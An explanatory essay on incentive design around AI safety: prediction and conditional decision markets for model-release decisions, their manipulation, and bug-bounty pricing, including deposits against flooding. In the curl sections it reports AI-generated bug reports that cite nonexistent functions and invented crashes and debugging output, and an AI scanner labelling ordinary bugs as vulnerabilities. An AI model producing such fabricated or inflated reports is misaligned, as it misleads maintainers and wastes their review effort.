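Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give two examples of moral hazard in prediction markets. Someone might profit from a market on terrorist attacks by carrying one out, and an employee might profit from a company's internal market on a product launch by sabotaging the launch. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never gives participants a reason to do something that hurts the sponsor.

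Suppose a sponsor asks a forecaster for the probability p of a harmful event and pays according to the quadratic scoring rule:

payment if the harm happens = $1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

payment if it doesn't = $1,000 × (1 − p²)

A forecaster who can't affect the event earns the most on average by reporting their honest probability. But a forecaster who reports a 70% chance of harm and is able to cause it would gain $400 by doing so, because the forecast pays $910 if the harm happens and $510 if it doesn't. The sponsor can remove this incentive by promising another $1,000 if the harm doesn't happen. An honest forecast still earns the most on average, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

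| Reported probability | Payment if harm happens | Payment if not | Payment if not, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $190 | $990 | $1,990 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | $1,750 |
| 70% | $910 | $510 | $1,510 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The sponsor has to promise the bonus to everyone who might cause the harm. With 20 forecasters, that adds $20,000, and if the harm is rare, the sponsor will nearly always have to pay it. Shi and colleagues proved that any principal-aligned mechanism with n participants must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one.

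The bonus also gives any forecaster who would lose it a reason to hide harm that has already happened. No scoring rule can make every forecaster financially indifferent between harm and no harm. For honesty to be strictly the best policy, the payment after harm has to rise, relative to the payment after no harm, as the reported probability of harm rises, so the two payments can be equal at only one reported probability. The sponsor has to decide whether it is more worried about people causing incidents or concealing them.

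Delay raises the same difficulty. Suppose a team has to predict how many days it will need to fix a safety flaw, up to a limit of 20, and loses points for the square of its error. If it predicts ten days and finishes in eight, it gains by sitting on the fix for two more. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, showed that a team has no such incentive if its score never rises with the time it takes. Let r be the predicted number of days and x the actual number. One rule of the kind they describe is

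score = 2xr − r² − 40x

The best prediction is still the number of days the team expects on average, but the team now loses 40 points if it waits from day eight to day ten. Bacon and colleagues apply the same condition to the combined score of a worker and a manager, because otherwise the two could agree on a late date and work slowly enough to hit it.

None of these rules can cancel a bet made elsewhere. Someone who would lose a $1,000 bonus by causing an incident might still cause it to win $50,000 on Polymarket. According to *What are prediction markets?*, supporters of these markets reply that ordinary financial markets already offer similar temptations and that existing law usually deters people from acting on them. For example, a person can bet against a company's shares and then sabotage its factory. Their argument is stronger for crimes that police investigate than for an AI incident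 that might look like an honest mistake.

US law allows the CFTC to bar contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and similar activities (Works in Progress). In November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on these subjects and on any individual's death. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber of Congress (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). Such a law would probably prohibit a contract on whether an AI-assisted terrorist attack will happen, but it might allow one on whether a model will pass a laboratory test of the skills needed for such an attack.

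A market on such a test is also safer, because an evaluator wants a tester with money at stake to try hard to make the model fail, as long as the failure stays inside the test.

### Should the model be released?

A laboratory might want to use a market to predict whether there will be a serious incident if it releases a model. The usual design is a conditional market, which refunds everyone if the laboratory decides not to release. The price then estimates the chance of an incident in cases where the laboratory goes ahead with the release, which may be very different from the danger of releasing the model today.

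Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 40% chance of causing an incident, and a sound one has a 4% chance, so the overall risk is 22%. Traders know that the laboratory will release the model only if it passes a final test that catches 90% of flawed models. They correctly price the contract on an incident, conditional on release, at about 7 cents. If managers see that price, decide the model is safe and release it without the test, they take a 22% risk.

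An evaluator can sometimes see the effect of a decision by watching an ordinary market price when the news comes out. *Mantic Monday* does this for the US government's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Traders' estimate of the company's valuation at its initial public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation above $500 billion fell from 90% to 76% and recovered only to 83%. This method works only after the decision, so it can't help someone decide whether to release a model.

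Conditional markets also give experts a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates this with the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, and the same numbers fit a choice between two safeguards. Suppose the markets give safeguard A a 60% chance of preventing an incident and safeguard B an 80% chance, but a tester knows that A's chance is really 70% and that B's price is right. If the organiser adopts the safeguard with the higher price and cancels all trades on the other, the tester earns nothing by correcting A's price alone. By also pushing B's price below 70%, the tester can get A adopted and profit from the correction.

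If the tester raises A to 70% and leaves B alone, the laboratory picks B, cancels the trades on A, and the tester earns nothing. If the tester also pushes B below 70%, the laboratory picks A, the worse safeguard. The tester then profits from correcting A's price and loses nothing on the false trade on B, because the laboratory cancels it. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* traces the problem to the fact that some markets are voided and prices decide which ones. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this manipulation if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

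Chen and colleagues solve this by having the laboratory choose at random some of the time. Every option must have some chance of being picked, and the sponsor divides each payment by that chance. If the laboratory picks A only one time in ten, trades on A pay ten times as much when they count. The tester's average profit from A is the same however likely the laboratory is to pick it, so the tester gains nothing by lying about B. This also removes the confusion between cause and correlation, provided the laboratory uses only the market prices and a random draw.

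This solution has a serious drawback if one of the options is dangerous. Suppose a market on releasing a model would cost the sponsor at most $10,000 if release were certain, and traders then conclude that release would cause $100 million of damage on average.

| Chance of releasing anyway | Sponsor's greatest loss in the market | Average damage from random releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |
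| 1% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $100,000 |

Traders' losses grow in the same way. At a 1% chance of release, someone who would normally risk $500 must be able to pay $50,000. Chen and colleagues proved that every market of this kind that strictly rewards honesty needs random choices, but they admit that a manager's promise to sometimes hire the slower developer would not be credible. A laboratory's promise to sometimes release a dangerous model would be even less credible, and nobody should want the laboratory to keep it. Random choice makes more sense between two safeguards that are both good enough to use.

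A decision maker can also get advice without a random draw. Chen, Kash and Ruberry later showed that a decision maker can pay a single expert to recommend an action and get an honest answer for a broad range of goals. This loses the variety of information that a market can collect. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* keeps more than one expert but makes them compete, with each one's gain equal to the other's loss. If both know the same things, neither expects to profit more from one option than from another, so neither has a reason to steer the decision.

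In the safeguards example, the laboratory could use the more favourable of two forecasts for each option. If one tester gave B a falsely low forecast, the laboratory would still use the other's 80% and choose B, and the dishonest tester would lose money to the honest one. The sponsor would have to pay both testers a fixed fee to take part, because an ordinary subsidy, which pays for improving on a starting price, would again make some options more profitable than others.

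These results assume that experts don't care what the laboratory decides, which isn't true of a manager with a $50,000 launch bonus. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for such people, but a sponsor can't offset a bonus it doesn't know about, so excluding the manager may be simpler.

### Markets, panels and tournaments

A sponsor could also ask a panel of experts for their probabilities, or run a forecasting tournament that rewards the most accurate answers. The best argument for a market is that it can attract people the sponsor had not thought to invite and lets them bet more when they have better evidence. In June 2025, according to Asterisk, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of a US strike on Iran's nuclear programme. Prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and it later emerged that American bombers had already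 been on their way.

One success doesn't show that markets are generally better. For a broader test, a writer in Asterisk selected 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, of which 5,703 had settled. More trading went with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of them. Accuracy improved until early 2025 but not afterwards. The writer couldn't fairly compare these markets with Manifold or with Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting, because too few questions overlapped. He used to work for Metaculus and now sells AI forecasts, so he has some interest in the comparison. Still, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket has shown that it is more accurate than a good tournament.

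Tournaments can also reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose 100 forecasters all think a model has a 70% chance of failing a test, and the most accurate will win $10,000. If all of them say 70%, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster has a 70% chance. An organiser can remove this incentive by drawing the winner in a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters better odds. It could also pay each forecaster by a scoring rule, though the cost then rises with the number of forecasters.

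A panel can give an opinion on extinction, which a market can't price, and its members can explain what would change their minds. Nobody will be able to check the answer in time to reward it. The sponsor can give more weight to people who have done well on shorter-term questions, but only if it believes that skill at predicting next year's test results carries over to unprecedented events. Even good forecasts may go unused. Asterisk notes that Metaculus has produced well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with little effect on institutions, and that few people have taken up its conditional questions.

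A laboratory deciding whether to release a model could run a subsidised market on whether the model will fail a particular private test. Engineers who knew about a weakness could profit by revealing it through their trades. The laboratory would run the test regardless of the market price, so no trade would become void. It could then give the price and the test result to a panel, which would judge how much harm the same weakness could do outside the test.

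## Pricing a bug bounty

A laboratory can learn from a market price that a model will probably fail a test, but its engineers also need to know what to fix. The laboratory has to buy those details from someone who has found the flaw. Software companies have bought such details through bug bounties for years. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, and its largest single reward, in 2022, was $605,000 for a flaw affecting Android devices, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

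### Buying something you can't inspect

The finder of a flaw can estimate its worth, but the company can't judge it without seeing it, and by then the company can fix it without paying. If the company paid before seeing the flaw, it would attract people with nothing to sell. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) calls this a problem of fair exchange and argues that it gives people less reason to look for flaws.

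A published reward table helps because the company names its prices before it sees any reports. The finder still has to trust the company to put the flaw in the right category. Independent platforms such as HackerOne, which host programmes for many companies, make it easier to judge whether a company deserves that trust. According to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), programmes that pay bounties list their awards on HackerOne's website, so finders can avoid companies that pay badly.

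Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, describes a stronger safeguard: a trusted third party holds the reward money, checks each report, ranks its severity and pays the finder. Each finder has to supply a program that exploits the flaw, because the third party knows the product less well than its maker does. Without the third party, finders have to trust that the company will pay them to protect its reputation.

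Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues write in *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties* that companies sometimes refuse to pay or pay unfairly little, which weakens the incentive to report flaws to any company. Wheeler (2013) cited a report that Yahoo paid only $12.50 for each flaw.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, found that hunters ranked money as the main benefit of bounties and rated reputation and gifts as the least important. Hunters also cared about how a programme matched rewards to severity. Three specialists in serious flaws looked mainly at the top rewards, while three other hunters looked at the rewards for low and medium flaws because they didn't expect to find anything worse. Raising only the top rewards may therefore do little to attract hunters who don't expect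 to find serious flaws.

### Rules and rewards

A programme's scope lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Within that scope, the reward usually depends on what an attacker could do and how sensitive the product is. Google's main programme raised its rewards in July 2024, after making no substantial change since 2013. These are some of the maximum rewards from the tables reproduced by Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*:

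| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive products, before | After | Ordinary products, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $31,337 | $75,000 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 | $13,337 | $50,000 |
| Running code in a user's browser or app | $7,500 | $20,000 | $3,133.70 | $10,000 |

A panel at Google sets the final amount. It can add a bonus for a good report or pay less if the flaw is hard to exploit. Hunters should not expect the maximum, since Google paid an average of $16,626 for flaws in the most sensitive tier after the increase.

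Only the first valid report of a flaw earns a reward. Otherwise a hunter could ask ten friends to report the same flaw and collect more rewards. The rule also means that a hunter can earn nothing for good work. If a hunter expects one in five of their valid reports to be a duplicate, a $10,000 reward is worth $8,000 on average.

Google also closes a report without a reward if its own staff found the flaw first, but an outsider can't easily verify that they did. When its staff find a flaw, a company could publish a dated digital fingerprint of their record of it, then reveal the record if it rejects a report for this reason.

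Hunters also risk legal trouble. *Bugs in the System*, Wilson and Schulman's primer for the Open Technology Institute, points out that several broad US laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguably make routine security research a crime. It adds that some programmes try to reduce this risk. A programme can do this by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. A company can't make that promise on behalf of prosecutors or other companies, so the scope should state whose systems a hunter may test.

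### Report now, wait or sell

Someone who finds a flaw can report it immediately, keep it secret in the hope of a larger reward, or sell it to somebody else. Waiting is risky because someone else may report it first.

Suppose the reward is R₀ today and rises by ε dollars a day, as in *Given Enough Eyeballs*, and that h is the daily chance that somebody else reports the flaw. The average reward from waiting t days is then

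(R₀ + εt) × e^(−ht)

Waiting increases the expected reward only if ε/R₀, the reward's initial daily growth rate, is larger than h, the daily risk of losing it. The best time to report is then after 1/h − R₀/ε days.

A study from Harvard's Belfer Center found that a second person independently discovered 20% of Android flaws within 90 days, or about 0.25% a day. If a $10,000 reward rose by $50 a day, a finder facing that risk of rediscovery would do best to wait about 200 days, earning about $12,200 on average. If the risk were 0.5% a day or more, the finder would do best to report at once.

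The risk that someone else will find the same flaw varies greatly between kinds of flaw. The Belfer Center study found that people independently discovered 15% to 20% of the flaws in its full dataset at least twice within a year. According to CyberScoop, a study by the think tank RAND found that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of the unpatched flaws in a private stockpile in a year. The two studies examined different collections of flaws, and Herr and Ablon (2017) caution in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate also depends on the period examined.

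AI tools have probably made waiting to report a flaw riskier. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before the company published a fix. A hunter who found a flaw with a widely available model should assume others can find it too.

Even if the reward is fixed, a finder may wait in order to turn a small flaw into a serious one. Suppose a flaw earns $10,000 today. Three more months of work would give the finder a 50% chance of making it worth $20,000, and it would still earn $10,000 otherwise. The average reward from waiting is $15,000 if nobody else reports the flaw first, or $12,000 if there is a 20% chance that someone does. With that 20% chance, waiting is worthwhile if the extra work costs less than $2,000. If the chance were above one in three, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if the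 work were free.

The company can remove this reason to wait by paying $10,000 at once and promising another $10,000 if the finder proves the larger effect within three months. It may have to give the finder an unrepaired copy to work on, since it will want to fix the original immediately.

Competing with outside buyers is harder. Breidenbach and colleagues write that in 2018 Apple offered at most $200,000, while the broker Zerodium reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways of breaking into an iPhone. A company that matched such prices would have to pay them even to people who would never have sold to a broker. Wang and colleagues note that brokers want a much narrower range of flaws, so most finders couldn't sell to one.

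A bounty can attract finders even when a broker offers more, if they fear prosecution, distrust the broker or don't want to help criminals. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that, in a model of the market, price wasn't the only factor in whether attackers or defenders got the flaws. The model suggested that defenders could reduce attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently by rewarding people who build tools for finding such flaws. HackerOne sells bounty services, but this result doesn't especially favour its product.

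A dishonest finder can also sell the same flaw twice, first to the company and then to an attacker who uses it before the company publishes a fix. Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward until the fix is published, and cancelling that part if someone exploits the flaw first. This deters resale only if the finder would lose more than an attacker would pay. It could also punish an honest finder if an attacker discovered the flaw independently.

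### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang and colleagues, who were affiliated with Google, used the July 2024 increase to study how hunters respond to money. They examined 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported to the programme between January 2023 and December 2024, excluding bugs from special grants and events.

The response was measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs per month divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 2 would mean that 10% higher rewards went with 20% more bugs per month.

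| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Most sensitive tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The 7.24 estimate has a wide interval because it rests on few bugs, about six in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. The tier depends on the product rather than the severity of the attack, so a severe attack on a minor product is not in the top tier.

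The figures also give a rough price for each extra bug. Google's monthly spending on all these bugs rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, each extra bug cost about $11,500. That is almost three times the new average reward of $4,175, because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway. On the same assumption, an extra bug in the most sensitive tier cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the average reward in that tier, because Google had received few such bugs before.

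After the rewards rose, a small number of very productive researchers joined. The number of people sending their first report each month did not rise significantly, and most newcomers never found a valid bug. Established researchers didn't drive the increase in the total, but they found more of the most valuable bugs than before, which suggests that they had moved their effort towards the larger rewards.

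It is less clear how much of this the money caused. Reports rose by an average of 12.9 a month, but a test for a sudden jump in July gave an interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. A delayed response is plausible because a serious bug can take months to find. The evidence for a jump was much stronger in the most sensitive tier. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained.

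Google also changed the reward table's categories when it raised the rewards, so some of the rise in top-tier bugs could come from reclassification, but that wouldn't explain the rise in high-merit reports. The average reward also measures price imperfectly, because it rises when hunters send better bugs. In two Google programmes whose reward tables stayed much the same, the average payment rose by 76%, while the number of bugs rose by 11%.

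Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out other influences, such as offers from brokers or changes in the number of bugs in Google's products. They also don't know whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs. Reports of the most valuable kinds seemed to decline in late 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones. The study gives sponsors reasonable support for raising the top rewards first, but much weaker support for raising all rewards.

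The study covers a period before AI tools changed bug hunting, so its elasticities may already be out of date. Google's open-source programme, one of the two used for comparison, stopped taking reports on product flaws in October 2026 after a surge in automated submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Google also had to change its Chrome bug bounties twice in 2026, cutting them in May and partially reversing the cuts in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). Google quadrupled the basic reward for flaws that corrupt a program's memory to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*).

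### Reading security from an unclaimed reward

If a company offers $10,000 for a flaw and nobody claims it, that should be some evidence of how hard the product is to break. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, used this idea to measure a product's cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. The company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairs each one. When the reports stop, it can claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward.

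The company can avoid overpaying by starting with a small reward and raising it until somebody reports a flaw. Suppose it would cost Alice $300 to find one and Bob $500. Alice would like to wait for a higher reward, but once it passes $500, Bob has a reason to find the flaw too. The company therefore pays about $500 at most, even if it was willing to pay $5,000.

Ozment recognised this as an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. After each sale, the reward returns to its starting level. In one example, it starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a claim. (Ozment gives the increase as a dollar a day, but the calculation uses a dollar an hour.)

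The company can estimate its budget for rewards as the starting reward times the expected number of flaws, plus the rate of increase times the length of the auction. If the reward started at $250 and rose by a dollar an hour, a year-long auction that attracted 20 reports would cost at most $13,760 in rewards, regardless of when the reports arrived. Checking the reports would cost extra.

Hunters need time to learn a product before they can find any bugs, so Ozment suggests a high first reward to attract them. The company should also promise a minimum duration or total payout for the bounty and give the money to a third party to hold. Keeping the number of hunters secret makes it harder for them to agree to wait for a higher price.

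An auction also creates moral hazard inside the company. An engineer could plant a flaw, tell a friend where to find it and share the reward. The company itself could cheat by having someone claim a large reward for a flaw it already knew about. It would then have to admit publicly that its product had another flaw, though.

An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security if few people are looking for bugs. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes adding artificial bugs to make bounties more effective. A sponsor could also use them to test how well hunters are searching. If hunters found 18 of 20 planted bugs and no real ones, that would be much more reassuring than if they found no bugs at all. The test works only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as real ones.

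The reward can also be much lower than what an attacker would gain. If a flaw costs $50,000 to find, a $20,000 reward will probably go unclaimed, but a criminal who could use the flaw to steal $100 from each of 1,000 customers would make $100,000. Ozment acknowledges that the total value at risk in a popular product will almost certainly exceed the reward, although criminals may struggle to turn access into money.

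The measure also assumes that repairs make the next flaw harder to find. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. In that case, a company might pay for hundreds of repairs and never be able to raise its claimed cost to break. If hunters also found flaws at random from a very large stock, they could wait for a higher reward with little fear that someone else would report the same flaw first.

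An unclaimed reward is most useful for comparing similar products that equally capable people are trying to break at the same time. Last year's result may mean little if a new AI tool has since made searching for bugs ten times cheaper.

### Paying for a flaw before it becomes dangerous

Breidenbach and colleagues proposed a way for a small bounty to compete with a much larger theft from a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. In their design, called Hydra, programmers write several independent versions of the same contract. Every version processes each instruction, and the contract acts only if all their outputs match. If the outputs differ, the contract stops and pays a bounty to whoever sent the instruction that exposed the flaw.

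A thief has to find a flaw that makes every version fail in the same way, while an honest hunter needs a flaw in only some of them. The exploit gap measures this difference, so a gap of 100 means an input is 100 times as likely to break at least one version as to break them all in the same way.

Suppose an attacker has found a flaw in one version and must decide whether to claim the bounty or keep looking for a flaw that works on all of them. Let α be the honest hunters' combined speed divided by the attacker's. If discoveries arrive at random at constant rates, the attacker's chance of finding a complete exploit before an honest hunter claims the bounty is 1/(α × gap + 1). Reporting therefore pays more if

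bounty > contract's balance / (α × gap + 1)

For a contract that holds $1 million, the smallest sufficient bounty is:

| Exploit gap | Hunters as fast as the attacker | Hunters a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | $13,158 | $117,647 |
| 4,400 | $227 | $2,268 |

The exploit gaps come from an older NASA experiment with independently written programs. Breidenbach and colleagues calculated that a single version failed at least 75 times as often as three versions failed together, and that the average exploit gap was 4,400. Both figures account for programmers making some of the same mistakes.

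The bounty doesn't deter an attacker who immediately finds a complete exploit, because they can then take the whole $1 million. Hydra also has to be able to stop safely, which a contract can often do but a hospital system can't. Breidenbach and colleagues judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six of nine well-known contract failures and helped only partly, if at all, with the other three, which include the two largest, affecting $480 million.

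Automatic payment removes the need to trust the company, but it also gives attackers a new reason to hold back a flaw. Blockchain transactions are visible before they are final, so an attacker who already knows a flaw can wait until an honest hunter tries to claim the bounty, then pay a higher fee to have their own claim processed first. The attacker therefore loses nothing by waiting, and the bounty would have to exceed the contract's whole balance to make immediate reporting worthwhile.

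Breidenbach and colleagues solve this by having the hunter disguise each claim as an ordinary payment and reveal it later. The payment includes a deposit, and the claim expires if the hunter doesn't reveal it in time. An attacker who can't see when a rival has made a claim has to keep making new claims, each with a new deposit, to be sure of getting in first. In an example with a $100,000 bounty, a one-week contest and claims that expire after 25 minutes, a deposit of $278 is enough to make this strategy lose money on average.

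Most software has only one version, but if it has several layers of protection, a sponsor can still pay for a way past one layer while the others hold. The finder then gets paid before building a working attack. The reward can be small if a complete attack would take much more work and other hunters are likely to find the same weakness soon.

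## Screening out false and low-value reports

Hydra can pay out without a human judge because a computer can immediately detect when two versions of a contract disagree. Most bounty programmes need a person to read each report. With AI, anyone can produce a report in minutes, but checking it may take days.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent half an hour on each, checking them would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. Contrast Security sells its own security tools and may have chosen an extreme case, but even a scan 100 times as expensive would cost much less than checking the findings.

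Someone can submit many unverified findings without knowing anything the sponsor doesn't. They collect a reward if one turns out to be real, and the sponsor pays to check the rest.

### How curl's bounty ended

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's bounty, which started in April 2019, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it closed. That is roughly $1,150 per vulnerability, which is cheap for software with billions of installations.

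Assessing reports was a much larger burden than paying rewards. Each report took from hours to several days to assess and usually involved several of the curl security team's seven members (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). In the first half of 2025, only about 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, so the team assessed about 20 reports for each one it found.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of the reports as AI slop. One example from his talk cited a function that didn't exist, a crash that never happened, and made-up debugging output. Most of the other invalid reports weren't obviously the work of AI, though he often suspected they were. He later put the share of valid reports in 2025 at under 5%, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

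Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell sharply, but GitHub's reporting system lacked features that the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne in March but still paid no rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

Reports then became better and more numerous. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of reports that were confirmed that spring at about 15% to 16%. According to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate. His weekly email of October 24, 2026 records about ten a day for several days that month.

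Ending the rewards probably helped, since people who invented reports for money no longer had a reason to send them. But AI tools also became much better at finding real bugs in the same months. Google's open-source programme, by comparison, was still paying for reports. When Google stopped taking reports on product flaws there in October, it said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Better AI tools evidently hadn't solved the problem for a programme that paid. Google gave no figures, however, and some of the invalid reports may have described real bugs that its rules don't cover.

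### A bounty that paid only for confirmed flaws

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, rewarded people who found flaws in widely used open-source software. It had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

Finders could claim a reward only after a project's maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published a notice, so an invented report cost the fund almost nothing. Even so, HackerOne (2026) stopped taking new claims on March 27, saying that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced that Node.js, a project that makes software for running JavaScript, had lost its own bounty as a result. The fund appears to have remained closed in early December.

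The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, so a $1,000 reward would include $200 for the project. If 15% of reports were valid, that would average $30 for each report the maintainers had to check, which is very little compared with the $800 that encouraged people to send them more reports.

### Too many real bugs

According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared at curl by October 2026. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months involved AI in some way, and most were accurate, but the maintainers were now struggling with the volume. They had refused all security reports in July to get some rest (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026).

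Some of the new findings mattered. The release of October 14 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first since 2023 that curl rated as high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Many more were trivial. On November 5, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 findings in one email, calling all of them vulnerabilities and attaching programs to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the maintainers' verdicts:

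| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

(The last one recommended replacing safe code with code that would have created the flaw it described.)

Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure somewhat. Still, 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, and 11 of those remained unfixed two weeks later. A filter for false reports would have done little to reduce the maintainers' work.

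Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers also see those flaws sooner, but Stenberg (2026) accepts this risk in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* because the flaws aren't terrible. The maintainers had considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but if they refuse to list a real vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, its finder can appeal and someone else will list it.

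A sponsor with a budget can also run the cheap scans itself and pay outsiders only for what the scans miss. It can pay for repairs too. Google, for example, now directs some of its open-source bug hunters to a programme that rewards security improvements instead of reports.

### What a deposit does

A deposit makes hunters bear some of the cost of a bad report. Let R be the reward, k the cost of filing a report, d the deposit that the hunter loses if the report is invalid, and p the hunter's own estimate of the chance that it is valid. The hunter's average profit is

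pR − (1 − p)d − k

so it pays to file when

p > (k + d) / (R + d)

If the reward is $5,000 and filing costs $1, a hunter who risks no deposit profits on average from filing any report with more than a 0.02% chance of being valid. A $50 deposit raises that threshold to about 1%, and a $500 deposit to about 9%.

The sponsor can also start from the threshold it wants, t, and work out the deposit:

d = (tR − k) / (1 − t)

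If a valid report is worth $20,000 to the sponsor and any report costs $500 to check, checking is worthwhile when the chance of validity is above 2.5%. With a $5,000 reward, the right deposit is about $127. Higher rewards may bring in better bugs, as they seem to have done at Google, but they also make weak reports more attractive. If the sponsor doubled the reward to $10,000 and left the deposit at $127, reports with only about a 1.3% chance of being valid would become worth submitting.

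A deposit that is too small won't stop someone who can spread the risk over many reports. Suppose a company sends 1,000 reports that each have a 2% chance of being valid. With a $50 deposit per report, it would on average earn $100,000 in rewards, lose $49,000 in deposits and spend $1,000 on filing, making a profit of $50,000. With a $127 deposit, it would lose about $25,000 overall.

A deposit also can't deter people who wrongly believe they have found something. If an AI tool leads a beginner to think an imaginary flaw has a 50% chance of being valid, only a deposit of almost $5,000 would deter them. They may learn from losing a few smaller deposits, but the sponsor has to check those reports first.

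In *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, the bounty platform Cantina gives the example of a $100 deposit and says it hopes deposits will deter AI-generated reports and exaggerated claims of severity. Ethereum, a blockchain project, makes hunters destroy some cryptocurrency before they can send a report. It gives no refunds, so honest hunters pay too. But since nobody receives the money, Ethereum can't profit by rejecting good reports, as a sponsor that keeps deposits could.

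Neither organisation seems to have published evidence that report quality improved. Ethereum still warns hunters that they will probably wait several days for a reply because of a large increase in reports.

### Honest hunters who can't afford to be wrong

The formula assumes that a hunter cares only about average profit. Someone with $600 in savings would be foolish to risk $500 of it so calmly. If this hunter's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth, the thresholds are much higher:

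| Deposit | Hunter who cares only about average profit | Cautious hunter with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| $50 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| $500 | 9.1% | 45% |

A $500 deposit would screen for wealth as much as for quality. The cautious hunter would not report a flaw that had a 40% chance of being valid, while a company with plenty of money would report one with a 10% chance.

A deposit can deter new hunters, who don't yet know how a sponsor judges reports and may underestimate their chances. A fixed deposit also discourages reports of small flaws, which earn smaller rewards. If the reward is $200 and a rejected report forfeits a $50 deposit, a hunter loses money on average unless the report has at least about a 20% chance of being accepted.

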